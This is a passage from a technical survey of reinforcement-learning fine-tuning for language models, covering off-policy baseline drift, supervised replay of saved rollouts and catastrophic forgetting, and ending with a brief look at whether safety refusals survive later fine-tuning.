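Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces noise on fresh samples without changing the average update. When the samples are old, it also changes the average update, and each change can make the next one larger.

### What the baseline does to old samples

In the running example, the reference policy produced A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose training has since moved the policy to (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), and the trainer keeps using the old samples and the old baseline of 0.1. The gradient for each sampled response is still its indicator minus the current probabilities. Averaged over the old samples, this gives

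$$(0.6, 0.3, 0.1) - (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) = (+0.2, 0, -0.2)$$

whereas fresh samples would give zero. The baseline multiplies this by −0.1 and so adds (−0.02, 0, +0.02) to the logits. A is already rarer than in the data and loses more, while C is already more common and gains more. The baseline therefore pushes the policy further from the one that generated the samples.

The reward adds 0.1 × (−0.4, −0.3, +0.7) = (−0.04, −0.03, +0.07), so the total is (−0.06, −0.03, +0.09), the same update the trainer made at the start. With separate logits, the total stays the same whatever the policy is, because as the policy approaches C, the reward's contribution shrinks and the baseline's grows by the same amount. Training therefore never settles, although in this example it moves towards the correct answer.

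Sheng and colleagues give the general form. Let $p$ be the old policy's success rate on a prompt, and let $\pi^+$ be the old policy restricted to its correct responses. With right-or-wrong rewards and a baseline of $p$, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\big[(r - p)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] = p\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^+}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] - p\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

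Each expectation on the right is the negative gradient of a KL divergence, so the update climbs the function

$$p\,\Big[-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^+ \,\|\, \pi_\theta) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{old}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\Big]$$

The first term pulls the policy towards successful responses. The second comes from the baseline and pushes the policy away from the old policy. Its gradient is zero while the two policies are equal, but once they differ, it widens the difference, whatever its direction.

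The danger is clearer in responses of many tokens. Suppose a response already contains a fatal mistake, so every continuation fails and has an advantage of −0.1, which comes entirely from the baseline. Two possible next tokens each had a probability of 0.5 under the old policy, and a rounding error has moved them to 0.51 and 0.49. If each token has its own logit and the step size is 1, the gap between them grows by about 5 per cent per update. After about 85 updates, the first token has a probability of 0.9, although it is no better than the second.

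Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, divide the average update after any given prefix (the text so far) in this way:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[A\,s] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[A]\;\mathbb{E}_q[s]}_{\text{drift}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_q(A, s)}_{\text{signal}}$$

Here $q$ is the policy that generated the samples, $A$ is the advantage and $s$ is the gradient of the next token's log-probability. Only the signal depends on which tokens led to which rewards. GRPO's baseline makes the advantages average to zero over all the samples for a prompt, but not over the samples that share a given prefix. The average is negative after a mistake, so drift pushes the policy away from $q$, and positive after a promising start, so drift pulls the policy back toward $q$.

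*ASymPO* (2026) describes a related imbalance. The advantages in a group add up to zero, but the loss multiplies each advantage by its response's negative log-probability. If training has made the failures much less likely than the successes, the positive and negative terms no longer cancel.

### Replaying a finished run

Sheng and colleagues tested how serious this is by repeating an RL run on its own saved data. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on math problems for 1,000 steps with MaxRL, a relative of REINFORCE that divides each prompt's update by the success rate, and saved the 4,096 responses from every step. Then they returned to the starting model and applied the same updates to the same responses in the same order. Perfectly deterministic computation would reproduce the original run, but in practice small numerical differences occur, and the baseline can amplify them.

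Under uncorrected replay, accuracy on MATH-500 rose at first and then fell to nearly zero by step 100. Adding token-level importance ratios, capped at 2, delayed the failure. Accuracy then followed that of the original run until about step 600, dropped sharply and only partly recovered. In uncorrected replay with a second model, SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, the KL divergence from the policy that had generated each batch grew by several orders of magnitude as performance collapsed.

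Their alternative trains a student model that starts from the same weights and makes one supervised update on each saved batch, in the original order. The student trains on every response, right or wrong, and uses no rewards. As noted earlier, such training minimises a forward KL divergence, here $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{old}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$. This reverses the effect of the baseline's harmful term, which increases the same divergence.

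The table shows the gap in pass@k between the student and the original run, in percentage points, averaged over values of $k$ from 1 to 32. Knights and Knaves is a set of logic puzzles, for which the researchers did a separate run. GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

| Benchmark | Starting model, average over run | Student, average over run | Starting model, end | Student, end | Student trained on last batch only, end |
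|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 5.5 | 0.2 | 7.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 4.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4.3 | 0.4 | 5.9 | 0.4 | – |
| Knights and Knaves | 49.0 | 0.6 | 71.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The puzzles give the strongest evidence because RL changed the model's performance most on them. On AIME 2025, the untrained model was only 2.5 points from the original run on average, so a gap of 1.1 points is weaker evidence. Supervised replay also recovered the final performance of runs with GRPO and with another variant of REINFORCE.

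When the student trained on the batches in reverse order, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 57 to 70 per cent within 100 updates, while it was training on the latest responses, then fell back to about 57 per cent as the batches got older. In random order, its accuracy levelled off below that of the original run. Supervised training moves the student towards the policy that generated the current batch, so its final performance depends mainly on the last batches it trained on.

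This suggests skipping the earlier batches. The last column of the table shows the results when the student made repeated updates on only the final step's responses, which were 0.1 per cent of the total. The last batch alone was not always enough. SmolLM2 ended 5.2 points short on school-level word problems with the last batch and 0.9 points short with the last 50. A model that solves mazes reached 15.7 per cent with the last batch and 24.7 per cent with the last ten, compared with 25.2 per cent for the original run.

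Repeating the RL updates themselves does not always fail. When Sheng and colleagues trained an image classifier with MaxRL and replayed the run, pass@$k$ stayed within 0.6 points of the original for every $k$. Supervised replay did worse, with a pass@1 of 56 per cent against 60. A classifier's response is a single label, so there is only one prefix. The average advantage after that prefix is zero, so drift cannot arise. This fits the token-level account, although image classification also differs from language tasks in other ways.

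### Finding good responses and learning from them

Sheng and colleagues conclude that much of the computation in RL goes into discovering a better distribution of responses, and much less into learning it once samples are available. A model that starts from scratch can learn from one batch late in the original run what that run took a thousand steps to reach.

Rewards are still necessary because they shaped the data. The policy that generated the last batch was the product of 999 reward-driven updates. The first batch, however, comes from the starting model, which the student already matches, so the average supervised update on it is zero. The student begins to improve only when it reaches responses from a policy that rewards have changed. A model that made supervised updates on its own unfiltered samples from the start would, on average, not improve.

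Training on a run's saved responses can pass its gains on to another model. One student trained on the final batches of a mathematics run and a puzzle run scored 46.4 per cent on mathematics and 68.3 per cent on the puzzles, compared with 46.4 and 69.7 per cent for the models specialised in each. A smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, did about as well on MATH-500 when trained on the larger model's saved responses as when trained on new responses from the larger model's final policy.

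### Which updates leave the best policy in place?

Supervised replay copies an existing run, so improving on the policy that generated the samples still requires an update that uses rewards. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, ask which of these updates are consistent, meaning that their average update is zero once the policy is optimal. The uncorrected update is not consistent. In the running example without a KL penalty, the optimal policy always answers C, but the average update at that policy is (−0.06, −0.03, +0.09).

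The theorem covers updates that combine a weight for each response, an optional KL penalty, and a baseline that depends only on the prompt. It allows two kinds of these updates to be consistent.

One kind weights each response by its full importance ratio. In the running example, with the current policy at (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), the ratios for A, B and C are 2/3, 1 and 3. These weights restore the current policy's proportions, so the baseline's average contribution is zero again and the update becomes (−0.12, −0.09, +0.21), the same as on fresh samples. But they are too noisy for long text, as described earlier, and the token-level ratios that PPO and GRPO use instead do not satisfy the condition.

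The other kind needs no importance ratios. It subtracts a KL penalty from the reward and uses the optimal soft value $V^*$ as the baseline. In the running example, $V^*$ is the value $V$ that Ritter and colleagues estimate, which is 0.247 when $\beta = 0.5$. At the optimum, C gets a reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.753 for having become more likely, while A and B get no reward but gain 0.247 for having become less likely. All three therefore have a penalised reward of 0.247. Subtracting the baseline makes every advantage zero, so the update is zero whatever the proportions of the samples. Training does not require knowing $V^*$ in advance, because the mean penalised reward of a group equals $V^*$ at the optimum.

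This gives only limited support to ordinary GRPO, because the consistent update puts the KL penalty inside the reward, while GRPO adds it as a separate loss term. Many runs also use little or no penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an openly available model, recommends a weak penalty or none for some subjects, such as mathematics. A run with no penalty and only token-level ratios satisfies neither condition.

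Consistency also describes only the optimum and does not guarantee that training will reach it. Cao and colleagues prove a performance bound for the KL method, but the bound requires the old samples to cover what every policy in the model class might produce. The argument also assumes that the chosen token fully determines the next state. This is true when a model only writes text, but not when it uses a tool with unpredictable output.

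### Lowering the baseline

Since the baseline causes the push away from the old policy, a trainer can weaken the push by lowering it. Arnal and colleagues proposed this in 2025 under the name Asymmetric REINFORCE. If the baseline $b$ becomes $b - \delta$, each response contributes

$$\big(r - (b - \delta)\big)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y) = (r - b)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y) + \delta\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

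The added term is a supervised update with weight $\delta$ on the sampled response, whether the response is right or wrong. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) likewise interprets it as imitation of an older version of the policy. The table shows the effect in the running example. The middle column gives the average change in the logits of A, B and C when the policy is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), and the last column describes continued training on the same old samples.

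| Baseline | Average update | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (−0.06, −0.03, +0.09) | approaches C, with logits moving at a constant rate |
| 0 | (−0.04, −0.03, +0.07) | approaches C, with shrinking updates |
| −0.1 | (−0.02, −0.03, +0.05) | settles at (0.30, 0.15, 0.55) |

A baseline of 0 removes the push away from failed responses, so the method becomes supervised training on correct responses. With a lower baseline, the model also learns to imitate the failures. This keeps the policy near the data, but it limits C's probability to 0.55 until the trainer draws new samples.

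Cao and colleagues interpret the lower baseline as pessimism, a standard principle for learning from fixed data. A pessimistic learner assumes that options it has little evidence about are poor. With a KL penalty and further assumptions about the policy class, Cao and colleagues prove that the method performs nearly as well as any policy that the old samples cover well, even if the samples don't cover every possible policy. The theoretical shift $\delta$ shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of prompts. Arnal and colleagues mainly studied the version without a KL penalty, to which this proof does not apply.

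A small independent test gave mixed results. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compared Asymmetric REINFORCE with GRPO under off-policy training on seven mathematics benchmarks. Asymmetric REINFORCE had an average accuracy of 48.4 per cent, compared with 46.4 for GRPO. It scored 9 points higher on MATH-500 and 5.4 higher on GSM8K, but on two sets of competition problems, AMC 2023 and AIME 2025, it scored 4.5 and 4.3 points lower.

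### Dropping failures

The trainer can also leave out failed samples, as YSS and colleagues do in Winner Advantage Policy Optimization (WAPO), the positive-only version of GRPO described earlier. They chose this approach after finding that tighter clipping could make the problem worse. They had used DAPO, a variant of GRPO with separate upper and lower clipping limits, to train SmolLM3-3B to answer questions. A stricter lower limit removed more of the tokens that had moved furthest from the old policy, but training still collapsed.

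To find out which updates caused the damage, they divided tokens into peaks and valleys by their probability under the current policy. A token is a peak if its probability is at least $\sum_j p_j^2$, the sum in their earlier formula (0.46 in the running example), and a valley otherwise. They then trained the same model on mathematics, using only one kind of token at a time.

| Tokens used for training | Entropy | Result |
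|---|---|---|
| Peaks in successes | falls | stable, but progress soon stops |
| Valleys in successes | rises | collapse into random text |
| Peaks in failures | rises | collapse into random text |
| Valleys in failures | falls | early progress, then repetitive text |

Importance ratios vary most for unlikely tokens, so tighter clipping mainly removes those tokens from the update. In failed responses, this leaves the likely tokens, and lowering their probability raises entropy. Stricter clipping can therefore make the model collapse into random text. Training on all tokens in successful responses was stable and matched DAPO, and this result led to WAPO.

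WAPO's advantage was largest where other methods collapsed or stopped improving. On OTT-QA, a test that requires searching for several pieces of information, it beat the next best stable method by 9.9 per cent with Qwen3-4B and 3.2 per cent with Gemma3-4B. On mathematics it performed about as well as the alternatives and sometimes improved more slowly at first. It did worse than GRPO on AIME 2025 with Qwen3-4B trained on one set of mathematical problems. GRPO scored 45.1 per cent, while the paper reports WAPO's score as 38.4 per cent in one table and 36.4 per cent in another. Discarding every failed sample makes training less likely to collapse but loses information that GRPO can sometimes use.

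*DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps most failures and removes only the stale ones. For each response with a negative advantage, the trainer computes the average over its tokens of

$$\log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

and drops the response from the reward part of the loss if this average exceeds a threshold. The probabilities in the numerator come directly from the program that generated the text, so the test measures both the age of the sample and the numerical mismatch between programs. It removes failures that have already become much less likely, and never removes successes.

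If each response in the running example counts as one token and the threshold is 0.2, the trainer drops A, whose value is log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, and keeps B, whose value is 0. The average update changes from (−0.06, −0.03, +0.09) to about (−0.02, −0.05, +0.07). A's logit falls more slowly, and the policy still learns from B's failure. The developers state that masking made some otherwise unstable training scenarios more stable, but they report no measurements of its effect alone.

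### When positive-only training is unstable

Marek and Ryabinin found a case where removing negative gradients made training less stable. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on Countdown, an arithmetic game, and slightly altered the weights of the sampler, the model that generated the responses. When the sampler stayed fixed throughout training, only rewards of 1 and 0 without a baseline, which produce no negative gradients, gave stable results. When they gave the sampler new weights after every update, with the same kind of alteration, those rewards were the least stable choice and GRPO's group baseline was the most stable.

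Positive-only training moves the policy towards whatever the sampler produces. If the sampler is fixed, the target is fixed too, and training can converge. But if the sampler is a distorted copy of the current policy, each update moves the policy towards the distortion, and the next copy adds the distortion again, so the target keeps moving and the policy drifts with it. A group baseline reduces this drift because positive and negative advantages partly offset each other.

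The finding limits how far the WAPO results generalise. YSS and colleagues tested ordinary stale samples and kept importance ratios and clipping in the loss, whereas Marek and Ryabinin deliberately distorted the sampler and applied no correction. Positive-only training is therefore well supported for fixed datasets but riskier when the sampler has a persistent bias, for example from running at low numerical precision to save time.

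Their own remedy, score centering, subtracts the average gradient under the sampler from each token's gradient. This removes drift at every prefix without multiplying by a noisy ratio. In tests on models with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, it matched or outperformed importance ratios when the sampler ran at reduced precision, and its advantage grew as the mismatch worsened. For stale samples, combining it with importance ratios worked best.

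Even with score centering and importance ratios, the student in Sheng and colleagues' RL replay eventually fell behind the original run. Removing drift keeps a gap between the student and the policy that generated the data from widening on its own, but it does not close a gap caused by other errors. Supervised replay closes that gap by pulling the student back towards the policy that generated the data.

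### Is the loss function to blame?

*Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) examines the shape of the loss as a possible cause. The supervised loss is convex in the logits, but PPO's clipped loss is not. A convex function curves upwards everywhere, so following its slope downhill cannot end in a minimum that isn't the lowest point.

The difference shows in the size of the updates. If a token has probability $p$, the supervised gradient on its own logit has size $1 - p$, which shrinks as training succeeds. When PPO pushes a token down, the size is

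$$\frac{|A|\,p(1-p)}{p_{\mathrm{old}}}$$

which is largest at $p = 0.5$. If the token starts at 0.9 and clipping stops the update at 0.72, the gradient more than doubles before it disappears. In the experiments, gradients did grow in this way for tokens with negative advantages, and these tokens dominated the updates. After about 6,000 steps, PPO's gradients began to fluctuate, entropy rose sharply and accuracy fell.

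Clipping and importance ratios cannot be the whole cause, because a negative coefficient makes the loss non-convex even without them. The REINFORCE loss $-c \log \pi_\theta$ is convex in the logits when $c$ is positive but concave when $c$ is negative. With a negative $c$, the gradient on a token's logit grows roughly tenfold as training pushes the token's probability from 0.9 towards zero. Nothing in this loss stops that push, whereas PPO's clipping at least limits it.

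The proposed remedy, Logits Convex Optimization (LCO), adds $A/\beta$ to each token's old logit and trains the policy to match the result. A token with a negative advantage then has a specific lower probability as its target, and the gradient shrinks as the policy approaches it. The argument that convexity in the logits stabilizes training of the whole network relies on the assumption that logits respond almost linearly to small changes in the parameters.

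With Qwen3-4B, the best version of LCO scored 73.2 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 67.8 for PPO and 67.6 for GRPO. But LCO used more information in that test than a method that uses only sampled tokens, because it received an estimated advantage for every token in the vocabulary. With only right-or-wrong rewards on sampled tokens, the same version beat GRPO by 5.2 points with Qwen3-1.7B and by 1.5 points with Qwen2.5-1.5B, though the 1.5-point gap was smaller than the reported spread.

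## Which methods preserve what the model could already do?

A model can train stably on a new task and still lose earlier abilities. For example, a model that has learned to answer chemistry questions may become worse at writing code. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. Comparisons between methods have to account for how much the model learned with each one, since a method that barely changes the model will cause little forgetting.

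### Forgetting at equal performance

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, which they ran with right-or-wrong rewards and no KL penalty. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, training dozens of models with different hyperparameters, such as learning rates and batch sizes. They measured older abilities on six standard benchmarks covering knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction following and programming. For each method, they then traced the best available trade-off between new-task accuracy and older abilities.

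As accuracy on the new task rose, the older abilities hardly changed with GRPO but declined with supervised fine-tuning. The decline was sharpest when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses. The researchers found the same contrast when they trained a robot-arm model to pick up a can and tested whether it could still open and close drawers. Using a larger model did not prevent the losses. Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters started from different levels, but all lost older abilities as supervised fine-tuning brought them to high accuracy on the chemistry questions.

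### Fresh samples or negative gradients?

GRPO differs from supervised fine-tuning both in training on the model's own responses and in pushing some of them down. To separate the two, Shenfeld and colleagues ran four methods on the chemistry questions:

| Method | Fresh samples | Negative gradient | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | yes | yes | low |
| REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | yes | no | low |
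| SimPO | no | yes | high |
| Supervised fine-tuning | no | no | high |

SimPO is an offline preference loss that widens the log-probability gap between a good and a bad response without a reference policy. The good responses were the supervised data, and the bad ones were wrong answers from another model.

The difference therefore came from fresh samples, not negative gradients. The match between GRPO and REINFORCE fits the earlier result that a baseline does not change the average direction of learning on fresh samples. The offline half of the test is less conclusive about negative gradients in general, because it tested them only on wrong answers from an outside model. All four runs also used the same task. The comparison did not include sample reuse, and Shenfeld and colleagues list online but off-policy methods among the things they did not study.

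### Drift from the starting model

Their explanation is that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model on the new task. They measure this drift by

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before fine-tuning. The measure needs no data from older tasks, which is convenient because nobody can list everything a language model is able to do.

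This was tested over many runs on a toy problem. A small network first learned to classify pictures of clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones, then trained on the digits alone. For a picture of an even digit, any even label counted as correct, so many different policies could reach full accuracy. Forgetting was measured as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

Across roughly 500 runs per method, a quadratic curve in the forward KL divergence explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, and supervised and RL runs fell on the same curve. Changes in the network's weights explained between 34 and 58 per cent. Shenfeld and colleagues say that no alternative approached forward KL, but reverse KL explained 93 per cent. For the language models, forward KL explained only 71 per cent, which they attribute to measurement noise.

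The running example shows why fresh samples limit drift. Suppose B and C are both correct, and the reference policy again gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Each row of the table describes a policy with 99 per cent accuracy. The policies in the second and third rows result from training with a separate logit for each answer and very small steps.

| Policy | A | B | C | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$ |
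|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest possible | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 2.09 |
| REINFORCE, average updates | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 1.02 | 2.20 |
| Supervised training on C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 2.17 | 3.28 |

REINFORCE mostly makes B more likely, which the model already favoured, while the supervised trainer moves the policy to whichever correct answer the dataset contains. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, with right-or-wrong rewards, policy-gradient training converges to the fully accurate policy closest to the starting model. The proof assumes that training proceeds in rounds, and that in each round the policy fits its own correct samples almost exactly. Ordinary gradient steps do not fit the samples that closely, so REINFORCE in the example ends near the closest policy without reaching it, and longer training would favour B even more.

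If drift causes forgetting, supervised training on well-chosen responses should cause as little forgetting as RL. In the toy problem, the researchers calculated "oracle" labels, the fully accurate labels closest to the starting network's own answers. Supervised training on these labels caused less forgetting than RL did. A model trained on the outputs of an RL-trained model also matched RL's trade-off between learning and forgetting, much as supervised replay of saved rollouts recovered the performance of an RL run. The choice of responses therefore mattered more than the loss function. The oracle result is the stronger evidence because the researchers changed the drift deliberately, but they could only do so in the toy problem.

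### Does RL protect old tasks by making smaller updates?

*Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (Lai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares supervised fine-tuning with GRPO by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which processes images and text, on seven visual question-answering tasks in turn. Final accuracy was below the best reached on each task by an average of 10.4 points with supervised fine-tuning and 2.3 points with GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, accuracy fell from 47.5 to 30.6 per cent with supervised fine-tuning and rose to 48.3 per cent with GRPO.

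Shenfeld and colleagues describe this work as crediting negative examples. Its current text instead credits updates that shrink when a prompt's rewards vary little. Lai and colleagues measure the risk $\mathcal{R}(g)$ of an update $g$ by its size along the parameters to which old tasks are most sensitive. Under their assumptions, the average risk of an RL update is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{R}(g_{\mathrm{RL}})] = \mathrm{Var}(r)\, \mathcal{R}(g_{\mathrm{SFT}}) + \text{error}$$

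With rewards between 0 and 1, the variance is at most 1/4, and it is zero if all responses earn the same reward.

This explanation fits GRPO poorly. The theorem uses the difference between reward and baseline, but GRPO divides that difference by the standard deviation. This cancels the variance whenever a group contains different rewards. Training with RLOO, a variant of REINFORCE without this division, caused 2.1 points of forgetting, almost the same as with GRPO. The theorem also describes a single update, and a method that takes smaller steps may need more of them to learn the task.

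Part of the gap in forgetting may reflect how much each method changed the model. Supervised training used a learning rate ten times as high as RL's, and it learned some tasks much better. On questions about medical images, it scored 62.2 per cent and GRPO scored 41.3 per cent.

Lai and colleagues ruled out the KL penalty as the reason the model kept its earlier abilities. Average accuracy at the end of the task sequence was 59.5 per cent without the penalty and 60.0 per cent with it. But without it, training became unstable, and the researchers had to restart training several times on the later tasks. When the model reasoned before answering, it also mentioned objects that were not in the picture more often than it did with the penalty.

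### A test on more models

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, repeated the comparison with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or the arithmetic game Countdown, then tested it on the other two tasks, as well as on mathematics and two safety datasets. The supervised responses came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each cell gives the gain on the trained task and the average loss on the others, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

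| Model and method | IFEval, gain / loss | MMLU, gain / loss | Countdown, gain / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, REINFORCE | 17.8 / 7.7 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 7.5 / −0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, REINFORCE | 5.7 / 2.9 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 11.9 / −0.1 |
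| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

As in the four-way test on the chemistry questions, REINFORCE used rewards of 1 and 0 without a baseline, and it again caused little forgetting. In some rows this is weak evidence, because the model also learned little. The MMLU results for Llama are more convincing, since REINFORCE gained nearly as much as supervised training and lost nothing.

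Lowering the learning rate of supervised training reduced forgetting, but the model then failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with ten passes over the data instead of two.

Some of the loss may be superficial. On AlpacaEval, a test of general chat, Llama-3.1-8B's win rate fell from 41.6 per cent to zero after supervised training on Countdown, but was 42.0 per cent after RL. A model that wins no comparisons has probably begun to treat every request as an arithmetic puzzle, and it may still know much of what it knew before. But the damage can go beyond the form of the answers. Shenfeld and colleagues compared their models' internal representations of unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. On a scale where 1 means no change, similarity was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after supervised training.

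### How fresh must the responses be?

Chen and colleagues also varied how recently the responses used in supervised training were generated. In Self-SFT, the starting model generates responses once, and the trainer keeps the correct ones. In Iterative-SFT, the current model generates a new set at the start of each pass. Self-SFT caused a great deal of forgetting. Iterative-SFT caused mild forgetting or none, and it matched or exceeded the accuracy of supervised training on the larger model's responses. The researchers tested both methods with two Qwen models on IFEval and MMLU.

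The theory in *RL's Razor* does not easily explain why Self-SFT failed. Self-SFT trains on correct samples from the starting model, and *RL's Razor* proves that the distribution of such samples is the fully accurate one closest to that model. Self-SFT therefore had nearly the same target as the oracle. Yet after training on MMLU, Llama-3.2-1B had a KL divergence from its starting point of 39.3 with Self-SFT, compared with 4.1 with GRPO. One likely reason is that Self-SFT trained on at most five responses per prompt and went over them twice, so the model could overfit those responses and move far from its starting point even though the target distribution was close.

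### How well does KL drift predict forgetting?

Across all their models, methods and datasets, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between KL drift and forgetting, so a linear fit would explain only 27 per cent of the variation in forgetting. They estimated the drift from 100 examples per task. The table gives their results for Llama-3.2-1B.

| Training | IFEval, KL / loss | MMLU, KL / loss | Countdown, KL / loss |
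|---|---|---|---|
| Self-SFT | 52.4 / 6.9 | 39.3 / 34.6 | 796.7 / 25.3 |
| Supervised, larger model's responses | 61.1 / 26.2 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 1,254.7 / 24.2 |
| GRPO | 2.6 / 1.6 | 4.1 / 0.3 | 70.6 / −0.6 |

Pooling the tasks weakens the correlation between KL drift and forgetting, because the same amount of drift can accompany different amounts of forgetting on different tasks. GRPO on Countdown drifted further than supervised training on IFEval, yet it caused no forgetting. Within each task, GRPO had the least drift and the least forgetting, and the same was true for Qwen2.5-1.5B. KL drift therefore separates RL from supervised training well, but it did not reliably rank the two supervised methods. Across the two models and three tasks, the supervised method with more drift caused more forgetting in only two of six cases.

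*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and measured damage to circuits, the groups of internal components that perform particular computations. Supervised training learned the task faster but disrupted more of the existing circuits. The paper proposes this disruption as part of the explanation, because output KL does not fully predict forgetting.

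*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) compared GRPO with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and favour those that raise the reward. Under evolution strategies, drift grew several orders of magnitude more than under GRPO, and old abilities declined as it grew. Under GRPO, drift was not associated with old-task accuracy. Like GRPO, evolution strategies score new responses, though these come from slightly altered copies of the current model. Using fresh responses therefore doesn't guarantee that a method preserves old abilities, and how the trainer turns scores into weight changes also matters.

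### Why mode-covering training forgets

Chen and colleagues compared forward KL, which corresponds to supervised training, with reverse KL, which corresponds to RL, on a target made of two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. When the policy also had two curves, reverse KL preserved the old knowledge better. It moved the spare curve to the new task and left the old one largely intact, while forward KL took probability away from the old curve and reduced the overlap by 0.12. When the policy was a single bell curve, forward KL preserved more. At the same gain on the new task, overlap with the old curve fell by 0.64 under forward KL and by 0.70 under reverse KL. The usual account of the two divergences seems to predict only the single-curve result, since it holds that mode-covering supervised training should keep probability on old behaviour and mode-seeking RL should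 abandon it.

Much of this comes from the training data. Supervised training covers the modes of its dataset, and a dataset for a new task contains no old behaviour. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves for a similar two-part model that the best fit to new data alone gives the old part zero probability. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the training data comes from the old part, the best fit gives that part a probability of exactly $\lambda$. The reverse-KL target in that analysis already includes old behaviour. The comparison therefore depends on the targets as well as the direction of the divergence, as *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out.

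### When RL forgets too

In the simulation with two curves, RL also began to forget when the new task lay further from the policy's spare curve. RL can forget on real tasks too. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that earlier tests were outdated or too uniform, and finds that standard RL still forgets on a more varied sequence of visual reasoning tasks.

A KL penalty may not prevent forgetting. GRPO computes its penalty on prompts from the current task, which limits drift on older tasks only if their prompts are similar enough. Bounding forgetting requires measuring divergence on the old tasks' own prompts, which requires access to old data. For the same reason, drift measured on the current task may not predict forgetting. A model can stay close to its starting point on chemistry questions and still change on other tasks through shared parameters.

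However, RL on an unfamiliar task does not always cause forgetting. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* trained Qwen2.5-VL models on jigsaw puzzles, a task absent from existing pretraining data. The models learned the puzzles quickly with supervised training but suffered catastrophic forgetting, while with RL they learned slowly and kept their prior knowledge. In robot control, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found little forgetting when a model learned tasks one after another by RL, but removing any one of three conditions, for instance by replacing RL with supervised training, brought the forgetting back.

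### Does safety training survive later fine-tuning?

Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests before others fine-tune it for particular uses. *GR-SAP* (2026) cites earlier work showing that this fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when its data are harmless. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) recounts one proposed explanation, that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. If so, a small shift in how the model begins its answers could undo much of that training.

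Drift also appears to affect safety and helpfulness. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned models on school-level mathematics under a wide range of settings. Scores for both fell as the KL divergence from the starting model grew, though larger models lost less. If RL causes less drift than supervised training for the same gain, it should also weaken refusals less.

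*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) gives a theoretical argument for RL with a verifier, bounding the change in safety by its covariance with success on the task. The formula for the KL-regularised optimum shows where such a covariance comes from. If $s$ is a safety score for each response to a prompt, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[s] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(s,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

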